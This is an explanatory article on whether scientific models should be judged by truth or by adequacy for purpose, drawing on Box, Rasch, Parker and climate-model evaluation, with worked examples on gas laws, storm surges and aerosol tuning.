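# Adequacy for purpose and truth as standards for judging scientific models

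## What does it mean to call a model wrong but useful?

Under the adequacy-for-purpose standard, a scientific model is good if using it achieves a stated goal, such as forecasting tomorrow's rain or sizing a bridge cable, whether or not the model is true. A more familiar standard is how closely the model matches the part of the world it represents. Statisticians, climate scientists and philosophers of science have weighed the two standards against each other for decades, because nearly every model in use fails a strict test of truth, yet many work well. The British statistician George Box put this most famously when he wrote that "all models are wrong but some are useful".

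### Models, targets and truth

A *model* is an equation, program, object or learned network that people use to stand for some part of the world, called the model's *target*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, whose target is the full-size car whose aerodynamics the engineers want to know.

An *idealization* is a deliberate simplification or distortion of the target. A physicist calculating how a puck slides across ice may set the friction to zero, knowing that real ice has a little. Some idealizations only leave things out, others add something false, and many models contain both kinds. A textbook model of the solar system ignores nearly everything about the planets except their positions, and also treats each planet as a perfectly symmetrical sphere, which no planet is.

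*Representational accuracy* is how closely a model's implications about its target match the target. If the station is 410 meters from the hotel, a map that puts it at 400 meters is more accurate about that distance than one that puts it at 600, though the second map might be more accurate about street names.

A *world model* is the part of an AI system, explicit or learned, that predicts how the environment will behave, including how it will respond to the system's actions. A warehouse robot might contain a network that uses a camera image and a planned push of the arm to predict where a box will end up. That network is a model in the same sense as the wooden car, except that no one may have chosen what it leaves out.

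Truth and falsity apply to a person's claim that a model matches its target in certain respects, rather than to the model itself. A car-shaped piece of wood is not an assertion, and an equation becomes one only when someone explains what its letters refer to and which systems it applies to. The claim that the wooden car has the shape of the real one may be true. The claim that it has the same material is false, but no engineer makes it. Newton's theory of gravity, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, represents the changing positions and velocities of the planets but not their changes of color, and nobody counts this omission as an error. A user can also claim only that the model is right about what can be observed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls this empirical adequacy and asks nothing more of a theory.

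The claim has to include a rule for getting from model to target, and the rule may be far from obvious. Suppose engineers tow a 1:100 scale model of a ship through a tank and measure the drag. Even if the model's hull is perfectly shaped, they can't find the real ship's drag by multiplying the result by one hundred. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the relation between the two quantities is complicated and nonlinear.

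"This model is wrong" can mean that the model is not the whole truth about its target, which is true of every model and bothers no one, or that something people infer from the model is false. Philosophers who treat the fundamental laws or theories of science as the things that are true or false also speak of degrees of truth. According to another article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model is less true the more heavily it idealizes.

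### What Box wrote

The first half of the slogan, that all models are wrong, appeared before the second. Box (1976), in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, took it as a premise and drew two pieces of advice from it. First, since no amount of elaboration will make a model correct, scientists should look for an economical description instead. Box thought overelaboration "often the mark of mediocrity". Second, they should worry about what is importantly wrong: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

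Box added the words "some are useful" two years later, at a conference on robustness in statistics in North Carolina in April 1978, according to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). The full phrase is a section heading in the conference proceedings, published the following year. Box used it again in a 1987 textbook with Norman Draper, where they defended using a polynomial to approximate an unknown curve.

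Box's conference paper, *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), explains why elaboration has no natural end. Suppose a model treats some output as depending on a few inputs plus random error, with the errors following the bell-shaped normal distribution. Someone may object that extreme errors are more common than that distribution allows, and the statistician can add a parameter to cover this. But the errors might also be lopsided, which takes another parameter, or each error might depend on earlier ones. The shape of the curve and the choice of inputs can be doubted too. Each objection is reasonable, and more can always be raised. Lewis Carroll joked about the same problem in 1894, in a passage that Russell (2024) uses as an epigraph in *How the laws of logic lie*. A country makes a map of itself on the scale of a mile to the mile, the farmers complain that it will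 shut out the sunlight, and people end up using the country as its own map.

Box's remedy was to start with a simple model, act briefly as its sponsor, then turn critic and check the residuals, the gaps between the model's output and the data, for patterns that call for a repair. His example of a simple model worth having was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed amount of gas through a constant R. The law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is often a good approximation, and its form comes from a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box wrote that there is no need to ask whether such a model is true. If truth means the whole truth, the answer must be no, and the only question of interest is "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

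### One gas at two pressures

A short calculation shows how much hangs on where someone applies the law. Take one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 350 kelvin, or 77 °C. The ideal gas law treats the molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation, a nineteenth-century refinement, corrects both assumptions:

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

Here b allows for the space that the molecules take up and a for their attraction to one another. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 liters per mole and a is about 3.64, in units of liters, bars and moles. At 350 kelvin RT comes to 29.10 liter-bars per mole. Putting in a roomy volume and then one a hundred times smaller gives these pressures:

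| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Excess in the ideal figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 liters | 1.455 bar | 1.449 bar | 0.4 percent |
| 0.2 liters | 145.5 bar | 94.0 bar | 55 percent |

In 20 liters the molecules are far apart, so their size and attraction hardly count. In 0.2 liters the molecules themselves take up about a fifth of the space and pull on each other strongly. The idealizations are the same in both rows, and so is the gas. The error is negligible in one case and very large in the other. (The van der Waals equation is itself a model, and a more exact one would shift the 94 somewhat, but not by enough to rescue the ideal figure.)

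### Von Neumann and Rasch

Box was not the first to say something of this kind. Writers on the slogan sometimes trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, but the evidence for this is weak. Von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, does call truth "much too complicated to allow anything but approximations", but only in passing, while hedging a claim about whether mathematical ideas originate in experience. Another passage in the essay is closer to Box. Von Neumann reports that most theoretical physicists accept that their subject does not explain phenomena but only classifies and correlates them. On this view, a theory succeeds if a simple and elegant scheme covers very many phenomena, including some that nobody had considered when the scheme was devised. This standard does not require the theory to be true, but it also does not refer to any particular purpose.

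The Danish statistician Georg Rasch has a much better claim. In his 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests, he already held that models need to be applicable, not true. He went further in his comments at a 1973 conference in Aarhus, published as *All Statistical Models are Wrong!*, which contain most of what Box would say and something that Box's slogan lacks. Rasch called every model "basically wrong", meaning that it is bound to fail a statistical test once there are enough data. He had no sympathy for relaxing the test when that happens, but he did not think a failed test shows that the model is too bad to apply.

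Rasch's example was the pendulum of elementary physics, a heavy point swinging without friction on a weightless string in a vacuum. This model describes a real pendulum well for a short time, until the real swings become noticeably smaller than the model's. With a term for friction, the model works for days before another systematic deviation appears. A physicist could then correct for air resistance, but geophysicists didn't need to, because they were using the pendulum to measure the strength of gravity to seven decimal places, and the model with friction was already good enough for that. Rasch concluded that nobody should think any model correct, but that statisticians "should certainly aim at making them adequate for our purposes".

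Per Martin-Löf's paper proposed a single number for the information lost when a model replaces the data. In discussing the paper, Rasch liked the idea but warned that the total loss can be small and still include the information that some use of the model depends on.

### Cox's objection

D. R. Cox, a leading British statistician of the twentieth century, did not find the slogan "all models are wrong" helpful. In a published discussion in 1995, he remarked that the word "model" implies simplification and idealization. It would be absurd to think that a few formulas could describe a complex physical, biological or social system exactly, so everyone who used the word had already granted that all models are wrong. For Cox, what matters is building idealized representations that capture the important and stable aspects of a system.

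The first half of Box's slogan, that all models are wrong, has some use as a warning to people who have forgotten it (Box also told scientists not to fall in love with their models, as Pygmalion did with his statue), but it can't help anyone choose between two models, since both are wrong. The second half, that some models are useful, could help if it came with an account of which errors matter for which purposes, but it doesn't.

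Box did have the beginnings of such an account elsewhere in the 1979 paper. He treated a false assumption like a faulty setting on an instrument. Let β measure how far reality departs from the assumption, with β₀ the value that the assumption takes for granted, and let g be the result that the statistician cares about. The error in g is then roughly

(β − β₀) × dg/dβ

The first factor is the size of the departure. The second, which Box called the specific transmission, is how strongly the result responds to it. A large departure does no harm if the specific transmission is close to zero, but a slight one can ruin the result if the specific transmission is large. Box thought that which departures to worry about depends on how common they are in practice, how strongly the procedure transmits them, and whether there are enough data to reveal them.

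The assumption that errors are normally distributed can be wrong but still useful for one question, and misleading for another. A statistician who wants to know whether several groups have the same average can use the analysis of variance, which is fairly insensitive to how heavy the distribution's tails are. To find out whether the same groups have the same spread, the statistician might use Bartlett's test, but then a departure from normality too slight for the usual checks to catch can invalidate the answer.

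The carbon dioxide example is similar. An engineer who uses the ideal gas law to check whether a steel cylinder can hold a mole of the gas in 0.2 liters will overestimate the pressure by half and build the wall too thick, which wastes steel but hurts nobody. A technician who reads 94 bar on that cylinder's gauge and uses the same law to calculate how much gas is inside will get 0.65 moles, missing more than a third of the gas.

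In a 1991 remark to epidemiologists, reprinted in *Statistics and Truth* (2004), Zeger called the question of a model's truth irrelevant and asked instead whether we would reach the correct scientific conclusion if we pretended that the process behaved as the model describes. This is progress because it ties the model to a conclusion, but the test still depends on truth, since a correct conclusion is a true one. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) observes that statisticians invoke Box's aphorism all the time, yet there seem to have been few if any attempts to examine in depth how to define a model's usefulness. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that nobody should call a model useful or useless in the abstract, and that what matters is the decision rule a planner chooses with the model's help.

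*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) objects to the slogan from the opposite side, claiming that "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful." The argument draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can only work out what people mean if most of what they believe is true. On this view, other analysts and the data have likewise forced any model in serious use to be largely true of its subject. The paper keeps Box's warning against endless elaboration and rejects only the idea that models are always wrong. It may well be right that useful models usually get a lot right. But calling a model largely true, like calling it wrong, doesn't tell us whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. The ideal gas law is largely true of the carbon dioxide in the cylinder, since the pressure does rise with heating and compression, yet the technician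 who uses it still fails to account for a third of the gas.

Scientific models can be judged by two standards. One is representational accuracy, by which a model is better the more closely its implications about its target match what the target is like. The other is adequacy for purpose, which the philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out in detail. By this standard, a model is good if using it achieves a stated goal, or is very likely to do so in a stated type of use.

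## What makes a model adequate for a purpose?

Scientists can test a hypothesis about a model, such as the hypothesis that it is adequate for a given purpose. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, considers it a mistake in most cases to say, as people tend to, that observations matching a model's output have confirmed the model itself. Scientists usually know already that the model is false in some respects, and people who believe that the data have confirmed it may trust its other results, including those that its false assumptions make unreliable.

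### One success and reliable success

Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, usually to learn or teach something, such as where a hurricane will go or which factory is polluting a river. The goal may also be practical, such as protecting a town from floods, but the model still normally supplies knowledge that officials act on. A goal can also include a condition on how someone reaches it. If a scientist wants to predict an event for roughly the right reasons, a correct prediction that ignores the event's main causes doesn't count as a success.

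Parker gives two definitions of adequacy:

- A model is adequate in an *instance of use* if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a *context of use* if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type consists of certain users, a method and a range of circumstances.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and she correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same approach would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. This is a weak standard. The definitions apply to tools of any kind, so if a forecaster flips a coin to decide whether to warn a town and it happens to give the right decision, the coin was adequate in that instance.

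The coin is not adequate in a context of use, because over many nights it will be wrong about half the time. Parker thinks luck is unlikely ever to make a model adequate in this stronger sense, unless the context covers only a few possible uses. A model that succeeds almost every time across a wide range of uses presumably has properties that explain its success. A model that nobody ever runs can still be adequate, because the definition concerns what would happen if people used it. A model can also be adequate in principle, with expert users and an ideal method, but inadequate in practice.

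A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many goals can be achieved to different degrees. If the goal is to improve Illinois high school students' knowledge of geography, a small improvement is a success and a larger one is better. For such cases, Parker ranks the possible achievements from the least acceptable to the most anyone hopes for. The higher the achievement for which a model is adequate, the greater its *fitness for purpose*. Suppose the least acceptable gain is 5 points on a test. If classes that use one model almost always gain at least 10 points, and classes that use another almost always gain at least 20, the second model is fitter. If half the classes that use a third model gain 40 points and the other half gain nothing, the average gain is also 20, but the model is not fit at all because it does not reliably achieve even the minimum.

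### The storm-surge model

A storm surge is the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a nearby coast. Parker imagines a computer model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed set danger levels in the next 48 hours. To be adequate, the model has to suit its target, its users, their method, the circumstances and the goal, all at once. Parker calls these the dimensions of a *problem space*, to which the model must be a solution.

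The table below varies one dimension of this example at a time and keeps the others fixed. The changes are hypothetical.

| Dimension | Original | Changed to | Why the model now fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Surge along the US coast | Surge on a large inland lake | The model lets water flow in from the open ocean, and a lake has none |
| User | Trained forecasters | Harbor staff with no training | They mistake height above sea level for the depth of water in the streets |
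| Method | The forecasters' usual procedure | The same procedure with fewer observations of the storm | The model starts from the wrong winds |
| Circumstances | Working computers and a climate like today's | Power cuts during the storm | The forecast arrives after the surge |
| Goal | Whether the surge will pass a danger level | The height of the surge to within 10 centimeters | Errors that seldom changed a yes-or-no answer now count as failures |

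The program is the same in every row. When the harbor staff misread its output or the power fails, it still represents the sea as accurately as before, so a loss of accuracy can't explain why it has become inadequate.

How a model should represent its target can even depend on the method. Suppose the forecasters' method underestimates a hurricane's winds, which alone would lower the predicted surge to 85 percent of its true height. Suppose also that a simplification in the model raises the prediction by 18 percent. The errors almost cancel, since 0.85 × 1.18 is about 1.00. If the danger level is 3 meters and the real surge will be 3.2 meters, the forecasters predict about 3.2 meters and issue a warning.

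Suppose a programmer now removes the simplification, which makes the model more accurate. The prediction drops to 0.85 × 3.2, or 2.7 meters, and the town gets no warning. If the forecasters instead correct their wind estimates and keep the old model, it predicts 3.2 meters for a harmless surge of 2.7, and people leave their homes unnecessarily. Errors that cancel each other, as these two did before either was corrected, are called *compensating errors*. Parker also mentions the reverse case, in which an idealization amplifies the usual errors in the starting data, and the model would work well if someone estimated those data differently.

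Adequacy is harder to assess than accuracy. Evaluators can check a model's accuracy one aspect at a time, but they can't assess its adequacy that way, because an 18 percent error in one part may be harmful or helpful depending on the other parts and on what users do before and after running the model. Weather forecasters, for example, routinely correct a model's output for known biases, so a bias in the raw output need not count against it.

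### Several models for one job

Even a complete description of the problem space rarely determines what the model must be like. The storm-surge forecasters could get the right answer from a model with small errors throughout, or from one with large errors that cancel. Parker gives an example in which the models have almost nothing in common. Two scientists want to know whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests the drug on animals, and the other simulates how it binds to molecules involved in the disease. Both models may be adequate, the animals because they share biological traits with people and the simulation because of the chemistry it represents.

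A more accurate model can also do worse than a crude one, if its accuracy makes it harder to use. Parker mentions a mathematical model meant for explanation, whose equations are very accurate but so complicated that users can't find the explanation in them. Storm surges can illustrate this as well. Suppose a teacher wants students to understand why hurricanes raise the sea more on some coasts than on others. A detailed simulation may reproduce the surge in every harbor, but its output is millions of numbers, and students won't see in them what makes the difference. A textbook formula treats the sea near the coast as a shelf of constant depth with a steady wind blowing toward the land. The rise in the water at the shore is then roughly

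rise = τL / (ρgh)

Here τ is the force of the wind on each square meter of water, L is the width of the shelf, h is its depth, ρ is the density of seawater and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a force of 3 newtons per square meter and a shelf 100 kilometers wide, the water rises about 1.5 meters if the shelf is 20 meters deep and about 3 meters if it is 10 meters deep. The formula leaves out tides, waves and the shape of the coastline, and no forecaster would rely on it. But a student can see from it at once that shallower water produces a higher surge, and making the simulation more accurate would not make that easier to see.

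### A water model for the Rhine delta

Parker's real-world example is a model of the Dutch Rhine delta that Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2014. The Dutch government wanted to secure flood protection and fresh water through the end of the century, without knowing how much the climate would change. Some early choices would also limit its later options. The modelers therefore set out to screen and rank pathways, or sequences of policies, and had to explore a great many of them within a five-year program.

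In *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, Lusk and Elliott (2022) describe how the team chose an integrated assessment model, which combines the social, economic and environmental sides of a problem, and worked with stakeholders to decide what the model had to achieve. The team needed fast calculations, so they gave up some accuracy, as long as the errors stayed too small to matter to decision-makers. According to Parker, the team also praised the model for being transparent and easy to alter, because they wanted to work through the options with stakeholders.

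A model can rank options correctly despite errors that would make it inadequate for other purposes. Suppose one pathway would lead to flood damage of 400 million euros and another to 700 million. If the model puts the first 10 percent too high and the second 10 percent too low, it gives 440 and 630, and the order is still right. The order is also right if both figures are 30 percent too high, but a finance ministry that budgeted from them would set aside far too much. If the true figures are 400 and 430 million, however, errors of 10 percent can reverse the order, so whether the model is accurate enough to rank the pathways depends partly on how far apart they are.

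The team couldn't check the model against the coming century, so they looked for other evidence. They ran it for past years and checked whether the part that distributes water among rivers and lakes correctly showed when certain lakes had passed the levels at which serious damage begins. They compared its results with those of more complex models. They also altered the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting fall in flood damage was plausible.

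The team concluded from the favorable answers that the model was adequate, but Parker notes that they did not explain why those answers, taken together, were enough. The check on the dikes shows why this gap matters. If the model rests on a mistaken assumption that the experts share, that assumption will make the results wrong and also make them seem plausible to the experts.

### Pure science and misplaced blame

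Parker argues that accurately representing part of the world can itself be a model's purpose. This is a reply to the possible objection that judging models by purpose seems natural for flood planning but is too narrow for science in general, because some scientists build models with no plan to predict, explain or teach anything. Evaluators also don't need a stated purpose for every check on a model. They can first find out how accurate it is in various respects and later work out what it is good for.

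The reply answers the objection, but it makes the view less distinctive, because the two standards are largely the same for a model with this purpose. Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, instead treats how similar a model is to its target and how well it works as a tool for answering questions as separate assessments. Jacquart still ties both to a purpose, which may be to describe, predict or explain. For example, a scientist who only wants to describe the solar system still has to decide whether to include the planets' colors.

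Another objection is that the view faults models for problems that lie elsewhere. An extremely accurate model counts as inadequate if its user can't follow its output or runs it with bad starting data, although nothing seems to be wrong with the model itself. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that purpose in that context, and may well be adequate in many others. Scientists also often need to know whether a model will work with the imperfect method they have. And calling the model inadequate doesn't commit anyone to changing it, since training the users or improving the data may be better.

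This seems right. If tonight's surge forecasts are going to be wrong, the forecasters need to know, whoever is at fault. But knowing that a model is inadequate isn't enough to know what to fix. To find out, someone has to vary the users, the method and the circumstances separately, as in the table above, and see which change restores success.

### Who chooses the purpose, and how good is good enough?

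The definition of adequacy in a context of use requires success to be "very likely", but Parker does not put a number on this. How likely success has to be depends on how much success matters. Evaluators should also take more care when wrongly accepting a model would do serious harm. Both decisions require a judgment about what matters to people, which evaluators can't get from the data.

Lusk and Elliott think this is a strength. They are writing about the *value-free ideal*, the principle that scientists should consider only what bears on truth when they assess a hypothesis. They argue that if the sole aim of assessment were to find out whether a hypothesis is true, only signs of its truth would be relevant. It is wishful thinking to consider a hypothesis more probable because it would be good for public health. So anyone who believes that social and ethical aims belong in the assessment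 has to accept that its goal is broader than truth. Lusk and Elliott propose adequacy for purpose as a systematic way to include those aims, and extend it from models to hypotheses and methods.

One of Lusk and Elliott's examples is a batch of belt buckles, which the philosopher Richard Rudner discussed in 1953. Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a sample leaves a 1 percent chance that the batch is defective. That risk may be acceptable if the buckles are for pants belts, but not if they are for seat belts. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that one scientist would then accept and reject the same hypothesis at the same time. Lusk and Elliott answer that there are two hypotheses here, both about adequacy. The claim that the batch is sound may be adequate for making pants belts and inadequate for making seat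 belts, and a scientist can consistently believe both things.

Lusk and Elliott discuss a harder case from chemical safety. California once tried a fast method of assessing whether chemicals are toxic. It made slightly more mistakes than the standard method, both condemning safe chemicals and passing harmful ones, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. Some philosophers would say speed should override accuracy here. Lusk and Elliott prefer to say that effective regulation requires enough of both, and that a method is inadequate if it falls short on either.

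This works for judging whether a single method is adequate, but choosing between two adequate methods requires ranking them. In an invented example, the standard method assesses 100 chemicals in five years and the fast one assesses 1,000. One chemical in ten is toxic. The standard method correctly classifies 95 percent of toxic chemicals and 95 percent of safe ones, while the fast method correctly classifies 90 percent of each.

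| | Toxic chemicals caught | Safe chemicals condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 9 or 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Fast method | 90 | 90 |

A parent living near a chemical plant may rank the fast method far higher, and a manufacturer may rank it far lower. Lusk and Elliott would compare the methods by their fitness for purpose, and they acknowledge that the ranking this requires may be hard to produce. Here the parent and the manufacturer disagree about the ranking itself, so the framework can clarify their dispute but can't settle it.

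The wording of a goal can also hide a choice of this kind. Suppose two surge models each give the right answer on 95 nights out of 100. One model's five mistakes are all false alarms, and the other's are all missed floods. Both are equally good at the stated goal of predicting whether the surge will pass the danger level, but that goal leaves out what a town would care about most, which is the kind of mistake the model makes.

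Parker (2023), in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science*, proposes that researchers translate a social aim into a research problem that fits it, and then justify their later choices as ways of solving that problem. For example, a town's aim of saving lives might become the problem of predicting surges while missing no more than one dangerous surge in a hundred. The town's priorities would shape the question, and forecasters could then look for the answer without consulting those priorities again. *Project(ion) Management* likens this to pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a research plan in advance, and points out that people other than professional researchers can help set the aims.

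In *Social values influence the adequacy conditions of scientific theories*, Brigandt criticizes accounts that must divide research into steps to limit the influence of values. Lusk and Elliott expect critics of the value-free ideal to say that accepting a claim about adequacy carries its own risk of error, so someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The forecasters in the example would face this decision when choosing how many past storms to check before trusting that the model misses only one dangerous surge in a hundred.

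### Convenient purposes

If a model only has to be adequate for a purpose, its makers may be tempted to choose a purpose it already serves. Vague language makes this easier. In *All models are wrong, some are useful… but how do you know?*, Nicolaidis Lindqvist, Collste and colleagues find broad agreement that simulation models should be fit for purpose, but also considerable ambiguity.

When evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests that they look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. The suggestion is part of a reply to Joel Katzav, who doubts that anyone can establish the adequacy of climate models for precise long-term predictions. Parker answers that scientists can ask whether the models are adequate for showing what might happen. This is honest if the users change what they do with the model. It becomes an excuse when the modelers lower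 the goal in their evaluation while officials still treat the output as a forecast.

Modelers can guard against this by stating the goal and the required performance before testing. Some engineers already do so for parts of a model, for instance by requiring that an output stay within 5 percent of the measured values. But a goal stated in advance can still be too easy. A storm surge model whose makers always described it as a tool for exploring possible floods may be adequate for that and still not help a town that has to decide by evening whether to evacuate.

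## How can adequacy be tested when the purpose is to project future climate?

Most of the climate scientists who estimate how warm the world will be in 2100 will never find out whether they were right, whereas forecasters who predict a storm surge find out within two days. Governments want the climate estimates now. The scientists' models divide the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. They use simplified formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a box, and modelers have to choose some of the settings in those formulas. The result is a *projection*, an estimate of what would happen if emissions followed an assumed path.

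### Why a match with the past is not proof

In the early 1990s, regulators wanted "verified" or "validated" models to help them decide, for example, whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because verifying something means showing that it is true.

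The argument in "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" starts with a woman who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a friend finds that she isn't home. She had meant what she said, but her mother had died, and her statement didn't allow for that. A groundwater model is incomplete in the same way. It requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere in a region, and geologists have measured this in only a few places. If the model's prediction fails, they often can't tell which of its many assumptions is to blame.

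A successful prediction is no easier to interpret. If the friend finds the woman at home revising, it doesn't follow that it is raining, since she may have stayed in for another reason. Likewise, a model that matches the observations may be wrong, because a different model could produce the same output or because two of its errors could cancel.

Modelers also *calibrate*, or tune, their models by adjusting uncertain settings until the output fits the data. Some hydrologists tune a model to one part of the record, compare it with the rest, and call the model verified if it matches. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the rest poorly, so the modelers adjust the settings again, which makes the supposed test part of the tuning.

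Even a model that genuinely matches past observations may become inaccurate over longer periods. Suppose a model's estimate of how fast polluted groundwater moves is off by one meter a year. After ten years its prediction is off by 10 meters, which could easily go undetected with only a few scattered wells, but after 10,000 years it is off by 10 kilometers.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can at most confirm a model, meaning support it to some degree. But they thought the same of every scientific hypothesis, since none can be verified, so their argument can't be used to distinguish climate models from the rest of science, or good climate models from bad ones. Making those distinctions requires working out how strongly a given match with observations supports a model, and which claim about the model it supports.

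### What a match supports

Parker and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd disagreed about this in a pair of papers in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker 2009). Lloyd held that people underestimated the evidence for climate models because they counted the successes one at a time. Models that get one quantity right usually don't get another equally right, so each further success is new information.

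One of Lloyd's examples is the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Models reproduced the change in its height well, and tuning can't explain the match because nobody had used this change in building the models. Models also reproduce the warming of the lower atmosphere together with the cooling higher up, a pattern that scientists expect from greenhouse gases. Lloyd counted two other kinds of support. Laboratory and field measurements directly support some parts of the models, and greenhouse gases account for much of the recent warming in all the models, even though the models differ in many other assumptions.

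*Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (Parker 2009) argued that matches between model results and observations might confirm hypotheses about what the models are adequate for, but not the models themselves. Parker argued that this makes evaluation considerably more complicated. Any success would count in favor of a model if the model itself were the hypothesis. But to treat a model's success with the height of the tropopause as evidence that it is adequate for projecting rainfall in Spain, someone has to explain how the two are related.

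Lloyd and Parker disagree less than this suggests. Lloyd assumed from the start that people judge a model's representation of the climate relative to their purposes. Parker later granted, in the jointly written *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker 2020), that a wide range of successes makes it more likely that a model's equations roughly capture the physical processes at work, at least on some scales. So variety of evidence matters on Parker's view too, but how much depends on whether the new task relies on the same processes as the old successes.

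### Direct and indirect tests

A hypothesis about a model's adequacy must be specific to be testable. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, give the example of the hypothesis that a model is adequate for predicting the change in mean surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C under a stated emission scenario.

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker distinguishes two ways of testing such a claim. In a *direct test*, evaluators try the model on a sample of the uses they care about. A company that wants a model to predict the output of its wind turbines to a certain accuracy can compare the predictions with the actual output each day. A model that succeeds only 95 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 59 times in a row (0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.048). So after 59 straight successes on typical days, the company has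 fairly good evidence that the model succeeds more than 95 percent of the time.

If each trial lasted a century, 59 trials would take 5,900 years. Even then, most projections would remain untested, because scientists run climate models for several emissions paths and the world will follow at most one.

That leaves *indirect tests*, in which evaluators check how a model performs in other situations and ask what this implies for the situation of interest. Parker compares this to testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists don't want to release radioactive material to test the model directly, but they can check whether it predicts how other substances spread in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor. Evaluators can also learn from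 how a model is built. For example, a climate model whose ocean has no currents is plainly inadequate for finding out how currents will change.

Researchers can indirectly test a model's adequacy for climate projection by checking how well it reproduces things such as the past century's warming, the seasons, the effects of volcanic eruptions and the last ice age. But none of these closely resembles a world with twice as much carbon dioxide and a rapidly warming ocean.

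### Two models with the same past

The warming of the past century may look like the most relevant test, but two models can both pass it and still disagree widely about the future. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while *aerosols*, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool it overall, partly by reflecting sunlight. Scientists know the warming influence much better than the cooling one. A very simple climate model is

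warming = s × (G − A)

Here G is the heating effect of greenhouse gases and A is the cooling effect of aerosols, both in watts per square meter. The planet warms by s degrees for each watt per square meter. Suppose G has been 2.5 so far and the planet has warmed by 1 °C. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response s | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Aerosol cooling A | 0.5 | 1.5 |
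| Past warming (G = 2.5) | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Future warming if G = 5 and aerosols stay the same | 2.25 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Future warming if G = 5 and the air is clean | 2.5 °C | 5.0 °C |

Both models match the past perfectly. If Model A is right, Model B responds twice as strongly as it should and its aerosol cooling is three times too strong, but these errors cancelled in the past. They no longer cancel once greenhouse gases increase and aerosols don't. If the aerosols disappear, Model B predicts twice the true warming.

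Tuning can produce this even when the modeler is careful. A modeler who believes that s is 1.0 but doesn't know A can solve the equation for A and get A = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. For any s of 0.4 or more, some value of A fits the past exactly. The modeler can therefore learn almost nothing about s from the past warming without separate evidence about the aerosols.

The pattern in the table comes from real models. Lloyd reports that the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl examined eleven of them in 2007 and found that they differed by up to a factor of three in the effect of aerosols and a factor of two in climate sensitivity, yet all reproduced twentieth-century warming well. Kiehl was not very worried, because he expected greenhouse gases to grow so much that the differences would matter little. Whether that is reassuring depends on the question. Models A and B both project a lot of warming if greenhouse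 gases increase, which may be all a government needs to know to decide whether to cut emissions. But their projections can be 2.5 °C apart, so they can't both be adequate for predicting the warming to within half a degree.

A test under different conditions could distinguish between Models A and B. Suppose the heating of the planet in some past cold period, with no industrial aerosols, was 6 watts per square meter lower than just before industrialization. Model A simulates a cooling of 3 °C and Model B a cooling of 6 °C. Geological evidence for a cooling of about 3 °C would count against Model B, even though both models fit the twentieth century equally well.

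### Using the same data twice

Many climate scientists conclude from cases like this that data used to tune a model can't also support it, and that testing requires separate data. Steele and Werndl say this is far from obviously true. On the Bayesian view of evidence, data favor whichever hypothesis made them more probable, so the same data can properly be used both to tune a model and to test it.

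They compare a straight line, y = at + b, with a curve, y = at² + b. Both include random error, and a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are sixteen versions of the line and sixteen of the curve. How well the data support the line as a whole depends on how probable each version makes the data, averaged over the versions:

P(data | line) = sum over a and b of P(data | line with a, b) × P(a, b | line)

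Suppose the measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the random errors have a standard deviation of 1, and all versions of the line and the curve are equally likely beforehand. The line with a = 2 and b = 1 fits exactly. The best curve, with a = 1 and b = 1, gives 2, 5 and 10. Averaged over all sixteen versions of each, the probability of the data is about 250 times higher for the line than for the curve. The same three measurements can therefore be used both to calibrate the line and to show that a line is better than a curve.

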